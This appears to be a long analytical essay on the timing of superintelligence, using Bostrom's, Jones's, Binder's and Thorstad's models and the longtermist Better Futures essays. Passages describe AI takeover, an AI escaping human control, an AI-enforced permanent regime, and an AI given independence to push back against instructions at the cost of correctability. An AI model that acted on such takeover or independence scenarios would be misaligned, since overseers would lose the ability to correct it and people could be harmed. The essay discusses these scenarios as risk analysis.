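In Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 1%, launching immediately is best for every rate of safety progress he tries except the fastest, and even then the best delay is less than two months. Nanda thought a 1% chance of extinction was enough to justify spending one's career on AI safety. The two conclusions are compatible, since lowering the risk before a fixed launch date still saves lives. But Nanda's 1% alone isn't enough to justify postponing the launch.

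### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

People may care less about years in the distant future. If they discount later years at 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence then makes life 1.8 times as valuable, instead of 35 times as in the simplest model. The highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching, falls from 97% to 44%.

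Other changes favour speed. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the 44% rises to 72%. If it is a thousand times as good, the best delays are shorter still, but there is a limit to how short they get, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy that life. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay stays above three and a half years however good life becomes.

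Bostrom also allows that the thousandth year of life may be worth less than the fortieth. He uses an estimate from health economics under which doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between death and twice as much life, but would accept one between death and three times as much.

The table gives some of the optimal launch delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The column headings show the risk if the launch happened today and the share of that risk that safety work removes each year.

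| What people value | 20% risk, 10% a year | 50% risk, 10% a year | 80% risk, 10% a year | 50% risk, 1% a year | 80% risk, 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | none | 14.3 years |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| Discounted, and life becomes twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | none | 27 years |
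| Discounted, twice as good, and extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

If safety improves by 10% a year, the answers in each column are fairly similar. If it improves by only 1% a year, the best delay at a 50% risk ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how people value later years. The paper's most pessimistic assumptions support a much longer ban. If the risk starts at 99%, safety work removes 0.1% of it each year and people discount at 3%, the best delay is 825 years, so nobody now alive would live to see the AI built.

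Giving priority to people who are worse off generally shortens the best delay before launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong, and the old and ill are the least able to wait. Bostrom considers an exception, the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from an early launch, and the best delay would be significantly longer.

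He thinks people find this view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence of how much a nine-hundredth year of life would be worth.

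### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The constant rate of safety progress in these models is unrealistic. Before the first superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

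A pause is therefore most valuable after the system is built but before anyone deploys it widely. Suppose the risk is 20% and improvements in safety currently reduce it by 10% a year. A six-month pause now would lower it to 19%. If those improvements reduced the risk by 70% a year just after the system was built, a six-month pause then would lower it to 11%. About the same number of people would die of other causes during either pause.

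When Bostrom lets the decision-maker choose both when to develop the technology and when to deploy it, the best plan in many cases is to speed up development, then pause for months or a few years before deployment. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the burst of safety progress, for which he gives a plausible explanation but no data. It also requires developers to pause when they have just built the most valuable product in history, and to keep control of the system while they study it.

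In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk. A very dangerous system would usually fail, but a system with a 10% risk would get results much like those of one with a 20% risk. The best policy is a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. If the system starts out fairly safe, this rule usually leads to a launch within a year or two.

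Bostrom says that none of this supports a particular policy, because nobody can set the date. A pause might come too early and make people less willing to pause later. It might move the work to military projects or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He is most favourable to a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, although he thinks current leads are only a few months. The United States and China might also agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. His long list of ways a pause could go wrong doesn't include probabilities, so it is a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

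### Jones's and Binder's models

Two earlier models show which of these assumptions matter most. Charles Jones's model of safety spending assumes that AI will arrive, but in a separate 2024 paper he asked how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. As Bostrom summarizes it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

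A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Well-being starts at 6 units, and growth adds 0.1 units a year. People should stop using the AI when the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction equals the 0.1 units gained from another year of growth, which happens when well-being reaches 10 units. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 33%.

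If extra wealth loses its value faster, so that no amount could raise well-being above 7, someone who is already comfortable has little reason to risk her life to become richer. In that case, people should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

Longer life changes this result, as Jones also found. If AI halved everyone's death rate, the average remaining life would double. By Bostrom's simplest test, people could then accept a one-off risk of up to 50%, even if they gained no money. So for people who count only the living, the case for taking large risks depends mainly on AI improving medicine.

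A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom also summarizes, maximizes the chance that humanity survives instead of counting years of life. Waiting makes a safe launch of superintelligence more likely, but something else may destroy humanity first. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as it lowers the chance that humanity is still there. If λ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and r is defined as before, this happens when the risk from AI has fallen to λ/(λ + r).

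This is almost Bostrom's formula, but with humanity's risk of extinction in place of a person's risk of death. Suppose the other extinction risks come to 0.1% a year and safety work removes a tenth of the AI risk annually. Humanity should then launch when the AI risk is down to 0.9%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's person-affecting model. If the AI risk starts at 20%, that means waiting 29 years instead of eight months.

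Much of the disagreement about speed comes from this difference. An individual is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct, so someone who cares about individuals now alive has much more reason to hurry. But concern for humanity's survival does not always favour delay. If the other dangers were 2.5% a year, Binder's formula would also favour launching at 19%.

### Are the benefits and the cost of waiting realistic?

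The 1,400-year figure assumes that superintelligence soon ends ageing and that the treatments reach everybody. Bostrom calls it conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases, or let people upload their minds to computers. The figure is conservative about what a superintelligence could eventually do, but much less so about how many of today's eight billion people would live to benefit. Bostrom notes that new medicines need long clinical trials and then time to spread, though he says this about AI that falls just short of superintelligence.

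The model's death rate before the launch is a more serious problem. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be about 200 million people in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or less than 0.8% of the population. A constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first few decades, because most people alive today are too young to die soon. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as harmful as it is.

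Correcting this means using the actual death rate, which rises slowly as people now alive get older. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is then about ten years instead of eight months. An immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 6%, instead of 19%. So when the risk is moderate, even someone who accepts the 1,400-year figure and gives no weight to future generations should wait much longer than the paper's tables suggest.

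Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the case for speed. *Superintelligence 27* points out that once long life looks achievable by other means, people who count only the living should fear extinction again, because they have much more to lose. If such progress raised the average remaining life from 40 to 200 years, the best delay for the same 20% risk would be about 16 years, even by Bostrom's formula.

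Bostrom accepts this point. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people alive now would still be alive then. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. That likelihood matters a great deal, because someone who wants to save today's old people could also fund ageing research, or use less dangerous AI to speed up that research.

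The paper also leaves out future generations, as its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, indicates, and more speculative questions such as whether computer programs could have moral status. In its models, failure means a quick death for everyone, which excludes the possibility that people survive in conditions worse than death, under an AI or the humans who control it. Bostrom observes that a failed launch might not kill everyone, which would make a higher probability of failure tolerable, but surviving would be an advantage only if life afterwards were worth living.

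### Who gains and who loses?

The 40 years in the simplest model are an average. The table applies the same test to people of different ages, using rough figures for a rich country. For each age, it shows the highest risk of immediate death at which launching now would give a person a longer expected life than never launching.

| Age now | Years left without AI | If AI brings 1,400 years | If AI adds 20 years |
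|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 95% | 22% |
| 25 | 55 | 96% | 27% |
| 50 | 32 | 98% | 38% |
| 80 | 9 | 99% | 69% |

If AI brings extremely long life, age makes little difference to how much risk from AI a person could reasonably accept, because even a child has far more to gain than to lose. If the gain is more modest, an 80-year-old could reasonably accept more than three times as much risk as a ten-year-old.

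Bostrom argues that poor people should also prefer an earlier launch, because their lives are harder and they have fewer years left on average. He reaches this conclusion by assuming that they would share in the benefits. If only a tenth of humanity got the treatments, the average remaining life after a successful launch would still be 176 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no extra years and would be accepting the risk for someone else's benefit. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but says this is outside his paper's scope.

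Many people care more about their children's survival than their own. Bostrom thinks this makes little difference overall, because grandmothers who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake are offset by grandchildren who want an earlier one for their grandmothers' sake. That seems right if success gives everyone 1,400 years of life. If it gives them only 20 more years, the grandchild has much more to lose than the grandmother has to gain, and a family that cared equally about each member could well prefer to wait. Parents may also want their children to have children of their own, whom the model does not count.

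### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He accepts that an AI with the right goals could extend life radically. His first objection is that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today. He finds it almost as striking that the paper measures their well-being and ignores most of what they want. Many people, including Häggström, want humanity to continue after they die, so a calculation on behalf of living people should respect that wish.

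Even a weak concern for later generations can justify a longer delay. In Bostrom's model, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations could launch AI after about 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk would then be 6% instead of 19%. These people don't have to be longtermists, since they still value their own lives much more than the future.

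Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want the bargain. He thinks that most people, if asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not name 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey. Refusing even a 1% risk seems too strict, since patients accept risks of that size for much smaller benefits, but he is probably right that few would accept 20%. Health economists use choices about ordinary lifespans to estimate how much people value extra years, and it is hard to know whether those estimates hold for a life of many centuries.

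A heart patient also chooses the operation, while the people an AI company puts at risk have no say. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

A dying person could answer that nobody has asked her to consent to a delay either. This is a fair objection to a long ban, and a majority might vote with her. But most moral codes distinguish between killing people and failing to cure them, and Bostrom's models don't. He writes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, then, a 90% chance of killing everyone has the same value as certainly killing 90% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option,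 and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors.

Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom say he only calculated what one view implies. Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they do not hold, and Bostrom says plainly that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Häggström's suspicion still has some basis in the text. In his conclusion, Bostrom states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison. In one version of the paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy. In another, he writes only that this "becomes plausible", which is as much as the models can support.

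### Caution or speed?

The five premises of the near-term argument are only about the danger of AI. They give people who count only the living a reason to make AI safer whatever the speed of development, for example by funding safety research, testing systems before release or securing them against theft. To decide whether AI should also come later, those people need to know what a successful launch would do for them and how much safer a delay would make AI.

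Suppose the risk of extinction today is 10% and governments are considering a ten-year delay. About 8% of the people now alive will die during those ten years. If superintelligence would have given each of them 1,400 more years, the delay is worthwhile for the living as a group only if it lowers the risk by nearly eight points, to about 2%. If it would have given them only 20 more years, lowering the risk by about one point is enough. Safety work that removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year would bring it to 3.5%, which is enough if superintelligence would add 20 years but not quite enough if it would add 1,400.

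People of different ages would still disagree. A 25-year-old British man has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so he should accept the delay if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point, even if he expects to live for 1,400 years. An 80-year-old would probably die before the delayed launch, and if she cares only about her own survival, no reduction in a 10% risk could make up for that.

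The near-term argument therefore supports neither delay nor speed on its own, and MacAskill was right that it could turn some people into accelerationists. But to favour speed when the risk is substantial, a person who counts only the living has to believe that superintelligence would soon bring very long life to most people, or that waiting would do little to make it safer. Both beliefs are forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and they are at least as uncertain as the probability of extinction.

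## What else changes when future generations are left out?

How fast to build AI is one decision that depends on whether future generations count. Alexander claimed in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that such decisions are rare in practice. The five choices in the table suggest he is mostly right about whether to work on AI safety, but less right about which AI work to do. The table uses the strict form of the person-affecting view, which ignores people whose existence depends on what we do now.

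| Aim | Person-affecting view | Ordinary concern for descendants | Longtermism | Effect on AI work now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 100% of deaths rather than 99% | Slightly more urgent | Slightly more urgent | Far more urgent | Small |
| Lower risk permanently, not just for a lifetime | Little added value | Worth it for a few generations | Very valuable | Moderate |
| Stop bad values from becoming permanent | Only if they harm the living | Yes, for the next few generations | High priority | Large |
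| Prevent vast suffering in the far future | Little reason, unless creating miserable lives is wrong | Little reason | Possibly the top priority | Moderate |
| Protect digital minds not yet created | The same | Little reason | High priority | Large |

### Almost everyone, or everyone

Someone who counts only the living would consider a disaster that kills everyone only slightly worse than one that kills 99% of us. Most people make the same judgment when they face Parfit's comparison of the two. A grandmother thinking of her own grandchildren would too, since they would almost certainly die in either disaster.

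Suppose a donor can take either two percentage points off the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 99% of humanity, or one point off the chance of an AI takeover that kills everyone. If only people alive today count, the pandemic work prevents 158 million expected deaths and the takeover work prevents 80 million. A longtermist may expect a hundred trillion future people and give the pandemic's survivors a 10% chance of never recovering. She then values the pandemic work at about 200 billion lives and the takeover work at a trillion. She would value the two equally only if the survivors' chance of never recovering were 50%.

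Longtermists have reasons to narrow this gap. In August 2025, Forethought, a research group where MacAskill now works, published a series of essays called Better Futures. One of them, *How to Make the Future Better*, points out that a disaster with survivors could destroy the world's democracies and leave a less trusting and cooperative culture. Such disasters are also far more likely than extinction.

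Extinction may also matter less to a longtermist than Bostrom's figures imply. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't. If those civilizations would be as good as ours, the long-run value of preventing human extinction falls by perhaps 75%.

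An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilization, so a longtermist who opposes AI takeover has to believe that this civilization would be worse than ours. The near-term argument doesn't depend on this belief, because the AI would have killed everyone however good its civilization turned out to be.

### Safety for a lifetime, or for good

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Someone who counts only people alive today cares much less about whether it stays low. If people keep AI under control until about 2110, nearly everyone alive today will have died of other causes, and a danger that returns in 2150 can't hurt them. Someone who also cares about their descendants would want the risk to stay low for a few more generations.

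How much a longtermist gains from temporary safety depends on what happens afterwards. In the simplest model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, each century has the same risk of extinction, r, and the same value, v, if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

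Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but don't change later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher starting risk makes the cut larger, but it shortens the future that the cut protects in the same proportion. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century of human life, which is a lot but not astronomical.

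For people who count only the living, halving the risk matters more when the risk is high. Among eight billion people, halving a 20% risk prevents 800 million expected deaths, while halving a 2% risk prevents 80 million. For longtermists, halving either risk is equally valuable, and a cut of a fixed absolute size is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century to them when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%. The same cut prevents eight million expected deaths among the living at either level of risk.

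The result gives Alexander some support. If the risk stays at 20% a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, including this one. Counting later generations multiplies the stakes by about five, rather than the 12,500 it would be with a hundred trillion future people. A pessimist who expects this risk to continue therefore has much less reason to disagree with someone who counts only people alive today.

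Thorstad also considers futures that improve. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, and if it grows with the cube, about 60. If value grows by a steady 25% a century, the sum over all future centuries becomes infinite at 20% risk. Thorstad argues that nothing can grow like that forever, and that a person a million times richer is not a million times better off.

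In this model, a permanent cut in risk is worth far more than a temporary one. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 90% for this century alone is worth 0.9 centuries. Cutting it by 90% in every century, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. The two cuts are worth almost the same to someone who counts only people alive today.

### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists who think the risk is high usually reply that it won't stay high. Carl Sagan described humanity as passing through a time of perils, when it has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. On this view, if we survive that period, the risk falls and a very long future follows.

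Let the dangerous period last N centuries, and let the safe future after it be worth V. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth roughly

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V.

This is the added chance of surviving the present century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of reaching safety. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut when the risk is 20% a century.

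| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

If the danger never ended, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 0.1 centuries. So the cut is enormously valuable to the longtermist only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. When both are true, a higher estimate of present risk can strengthen her case again. If all the danger falls in this century, for example, doubling the risk doubles the value of the cut.

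Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis is true. If the present is dangerous because of new technology, later technology could be worse. He finds the appeal to growing wisdom too vague to support a fall in risk as large as the hypothesis requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that countries will leave much of the spending to each other. Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century. A few colonists on Mars also would not stop an AI that had already taken over the Earth.

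He sets aside the reply that matters most for AI, that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage the other risks. This reply supports the idea of a short dangerous period better than the other arguments do, because the same technology would bring both the danger and the protection, possibly within decades. But it requires people to keep control of a technology that might have killed them and then use it to hold risk down for thousands of centuries, which is possible but not a safe assumption.

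Thorstad says that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and that his models do little to weaken this near-term argument.

### Bad values that last

An AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still ruin the future if its owners have bad values. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill wrote that he thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost this way. Value lock-in happens when the values of powerful people or machines settle into a much narrower range than before and become very unlikely to leave it. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve almost any set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

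Forethought describes how a dominant government might keep power indefinitely. The government writes a constitution, trains an AI to enforce it and gives that AI control over the police and the army. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all, and regularly reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. The rulers can extend their security in stages, without planning for eternity. If they are secure for ten years, they can use that time to become secure for twenty more, and then for forty. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, notes that competition between societies might keep them changing, but that a single world government would prevent such competition.

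People alive today have good reason to fear a brutal regime of this kind, especially if new medicine lets the dictator live for centuries. But a permanent regime might be comfortable to live under. Forethought expects that rulers who could design the next generation would create people who liked the regime and never needed watching. A longtermist might think this future has lost most of its possible value, but someone who counts only people alive today has no reason to object if those people are rich, healthy and left alone.

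The person-affecting view is more complicated here because it has two versions, which Thornley calls narrow and wide in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Because a regime changes who is born, a narrow view implies that it hasn't made its later subjects worse off. On a wide view, we have no duty to create extra people, but if new people are going to exist either way, we should prefer the ones whose lives go better. Thornley argues that both versions fail.

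Someone with a wide view can think that extinction is bad only because of the eight billion deaths and still think that lock-in threatens trillions of people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism similarly concedes that extinction "would not be so bad" on a person-affecting approach, but says the case survives because there are other ways to improve the long-term future. So rejecting the value of extra lives can lead to a longtermism that puts lock-in ahead of extinction, rather than back to the near-term argument.

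Much of the practical work would be the same on any of these views. To prevent a coup that relies on AI, governments could require AI systems to obey the law, test them for secret loyalties and buy military AI from several suppliers. These measures also protect people alive now, who have less reason to care about Forethought's proposal that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. Forethought traces the idea to Thomas Jefferson, who thought no constitution should last longer than 19 years.

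### Distant suffering and digital minds

A future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that risks of astronomical amounts of suffering might be the top priority, depending on one's values and how much anyone can do about those risks. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the series for using a model that leaves out such futures, such as those in which a civilization spreads suffering wild animals across the universe, ignores the interests of digital beings or punishes people excessively.

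A longtermist who expected the future to be bad on balance would have to consider whether early extinction was the lesser evil. The near-term argument avoids this problem, since saving people alive today is worthwhile whatever their distant descendants do. But it also gives no reason to prevent suffering in the far future. Many people with person-affecting views think it wrong to create miserable lives, even though they see no duty to create happy ones. They can therefore care more about far-future suffering than about extinction.

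This disagreement affects some current AI research. One project tries to influence what an AI would do if it escaped human control. Such an AI might leave people to flourish on Earth and take the rest of the solar system, fill space with something worthless, or torture simulations of its enemies. Someone who counts only people alive today cares a great deal whether the AI would spare her, but if it would kill her anyway, she has no reason to fund research into what it does afterwards.

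Digital minds, if they are possible, would be conscious beings that run on computers. Forethought expects nearly all future beings to be digital, because they could copy themselves quickly and travel between stars more easily than humans can. It worries that people will get used to owning them, and that companies will train them not to ask for rights. But giving them full political rights could soon leave humans with almost no share of the vote.

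Self-interest often works against AI welfare. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) observes that people may want to deny AI systems any welfare rights because it is profitable. People also have selfish reasons to grant some rights, since an AI that is treated well has less to gain from a takeover, though granting too many too early could make one easier. These reasons about takeover concern human safety, so they would apply equally to a machine that felt nothing.

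Timing matters less to concern for conscious AI than to concern for distant suffering. If companies create conscious AI within ten years, anyone who cares about all beings alive at the time should care about it. People who leave it out do so because it isn't human or because they doubt it feels anything.

### The Better Futures essays

Most of these concerns belong to what the Better Futures essays call Flourishing, which means improving the future if humanity survives. The essays contrast it with Surviving, which means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and other catastrophes that would leave the future with almost no value. They estimate the value of the future by multiplying the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century (S) by how good the future would then be, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve (F).

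In MacAskill's illustration, the chance that we survive (S) is 80%, and the future if we survive is worth 10% of the best possible one (F), so the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

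These figures compare complete solutions, which nobody has. Forethought accepts that improving the future may be much harder than protecting it, since many of the measures need international agreement and the work may not produce results before AI arrives. The argument also gets much weaker as the chance of catastrophe rises, as MacAskill concedes in a comment quoted in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. With F at 10%, the ratio falls from 36 to nine if the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and to one if it is 90%.

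Forethought also argues that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may have the least valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that she did so in a badly run world. The future she saved is then worth 1.9% of the best possible one on average, rather than the 10% we would get by weighting the two worlds equally. This makes her achievement about five times less valuable to a longtermist, but doesn't change its value to the eight billion people she saved.

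The near-term argument gives little support to this programme because most of the benefits would go to people who don't exist yet. MacAskill imagines a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours with abundance and without its worst flaws. Nearly everyone alive would be delighted to live there, yet he thinks it might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. People alive today have almost no stake in the rest. MacAskill also says that special obligations to people in the present generally favour Surviving. Forethought expects people to spend far more on their own survival as the danger becomes clearer, but it finds "no comparable latent demand" for much of the work on Flourishing, such as making good use of resources outside the solar system.

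Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, disagrees about how much the work depends on longtermism. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, he wrote that longtermism is "rarely a crux" when he decides what Forethought should study, because most of its topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes. He added that his colleagues might not agree. He is right that AI-enabled coups could matter that soon, as could giving governments good AI advice during a period of rapid change. The ownership of distant stars seems much less likely to matter to anyone now alive, unless space settlement comes very soon and people live far longer than they do today.

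The two goals can also conflict in the design of AI systems. Forethought favours giving AI good moral character, partly so that it can push back against bad instructions, but admits that this may involve major trade-offs with keeping AI easy to correct. Suppose a more independent AI lowered S from 80% to 70% but raised F from 10% to 11.5%. The value of the future would rise slightly, from 8% to 8.05%. But if the catastrophe killed everyone, the extra 10 percentage points of risk would mean 800 million more expected deaths among people now alive. A longtermist who relied only on multiplying S by F would accept this exchange, while someone who counted only people now alive would not. Forethought doesn't propose such an exchange, and MacAskill says that the series does not require anyone to maximize good outcomes by any means.

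## Is the argument more than a choice of message?

A longtermist who would accept more danger to people alive today in return for a better distant future can still sincerely tell the public that AI might kill them, even though that isn't her main reason for caring. Nanda and Alexander were writing for a movement that included many such people, and some critics conclude that the near-term argument is just longtermism in words the public likes better.

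That complaint mixes three questions. The first is whether the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and support its conclusion. The second is whether the people who make it are sincere, meaning that they believe it and it is a large part of why they act. The third is whether they chose it because it persuades. A dentist who tells a teenager that brushing prevents bad breath has probably chosen that reason for its effect, since her own concern is tooth decay. But brushing does prevent bad breath, so the teenager still has a good reason to brush. Evidence about brushing would be more useful for checking her claim than evidence about her motives.

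### Pitches and branding

Both writers had persuasion in mind. Nanda uses the word "pitches" in his title, and he wants to leave out the moral philosophy partly because each additional claim might lose the listener. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander writes that longtermism rarely adds value in "practical and branding situations". He also likes to talk about existential risk because it avoids the accusation that the movement neglects people who are suffering now. These are reasons to choose a message, and none of them is evidence that AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, has also paid for research on such choices. Its *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* describes a grant of $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to different "branding strategies".

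The critics can also point out that Alexander's post asked readers to think about their own deaths, but he later admitted that his own concern rests on extinction being "extra bad".

Nanda is harder to fit into this reading. He works on AI safety despite his doubts about total utilitarianism, and he can't have been hiding a longtermism he doesn't hold. He admits that it is hard to spend one's life reducing a small chance of disaster, and says he is more easily motivated by intellectual satisfaction and by spending time with people who admire the work. The near-term argument seems to justify his career to him, while these other motives keep him going. Many surgeons also have mixed motives, and that doesn't mean they don't care about saving lives.

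Others share his view. According to the 2023 forum post *“Longtermist causes” is a tricky classification*, work on AI risk and pandemics had grown a lot, and many of the people doing it were not significantly motivated by the long-term future, though the causes were still labeled "longtermist". Zabel complained in the same year that the philosophical message was strained, because colleagues who cared about existential risk were making "awkward and convoluted rhetorical maneuvers" to keep calling their allies effective altruists or longtermists.

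People now say much the same things in public, at some personal sacrifice. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Hubinger backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing. These readings conflict, since only the first suggests that he said what he thinks rather than what would sell. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than any post, because he gave up a job. But it is weak evidence that the danger is real, because people also resign over mistaken beliefs.

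### MacAskill's reply: promote the goal

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill objects that people should promote their goals rather than the means to them, because the best means can change. He doesn't accuse anyone of insincerity. In one of his examples, someone who wants to spare animals might tell people to eat less meat for their health. The listeners may then replace beef with chicken, which would make things worse for animals. A beef cow gives more than 200 kilograms of meat and a chicken less than two, so a family that makes this switch eats over a hundred times as many animals. MacAskill's other example is the 1970s movement against nuclear power, which left environmentalists hostile to one of the best clean technologies available.

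For a longtermist, preventing extinction in the next few decades is a means to a good long future. If she recruits people through fear of their own deaths, they may lose interest once the danger decreases, ignore the risk that bad values become permanent, or even want AI sooner.

The goal depends on who is speaking, though. Nanda cares most about people now alive, so keeping them alive is already close to his goal, and by MacAskill's rule he should say more or less what he said. MacAskill accepts this. He advises people to promote whatever they believe most robustly, and he suspects that many are more confident that transformative AI is a huge and neglected issue than that longtermism is true. His reply is therefore good advice for longtermists, but it gives other people no reason to drop the near-term argument.

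Nanda answered that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the claims about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism gives them one more thing to accept. If 30 listeners in 100 would accept the claims about AI, 50 in 100 would accept longtermism, and the two are unrelated, an argument that requires both would convince 15 people, while one that requires only the claims about AI would convince 30. Nanda conceded that longtermism might work as a gateway, because people who accept it start spending time with effective altruists and eventually hear about AI. In this example, accepting longtermism would have to double a person's chance of accepting the claims about AI, from 30% to 60%, to make up the difference.

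Another commenter found that newcomers took the basic ideas of longtermism seriously more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally. If so, Nanda has dropped the idea that is easier to accept and still has to persuade people of the harder one. He agrees that it is harder to convince people of AI risk, but he thinks much less effort has gone into finding good ways to explain it. He also worries that some people who would accept the danger will walk away because they have heard it described as a problem for people who care about 10³⁰ future lives, and he wants them to feel welcome.

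### Lifland's worry about honesty

Lifland's objection is moral rather than strategic. He told Alexander it was very unclear whether people who give moral weight only to those alive today should put existential risk first, so it felt somewhat intellectually dishonest to pitch it to them as though they should. He thought it would feel less dishonest if speakers said openly that much of their concern comes from thinking extinction is extra bad.

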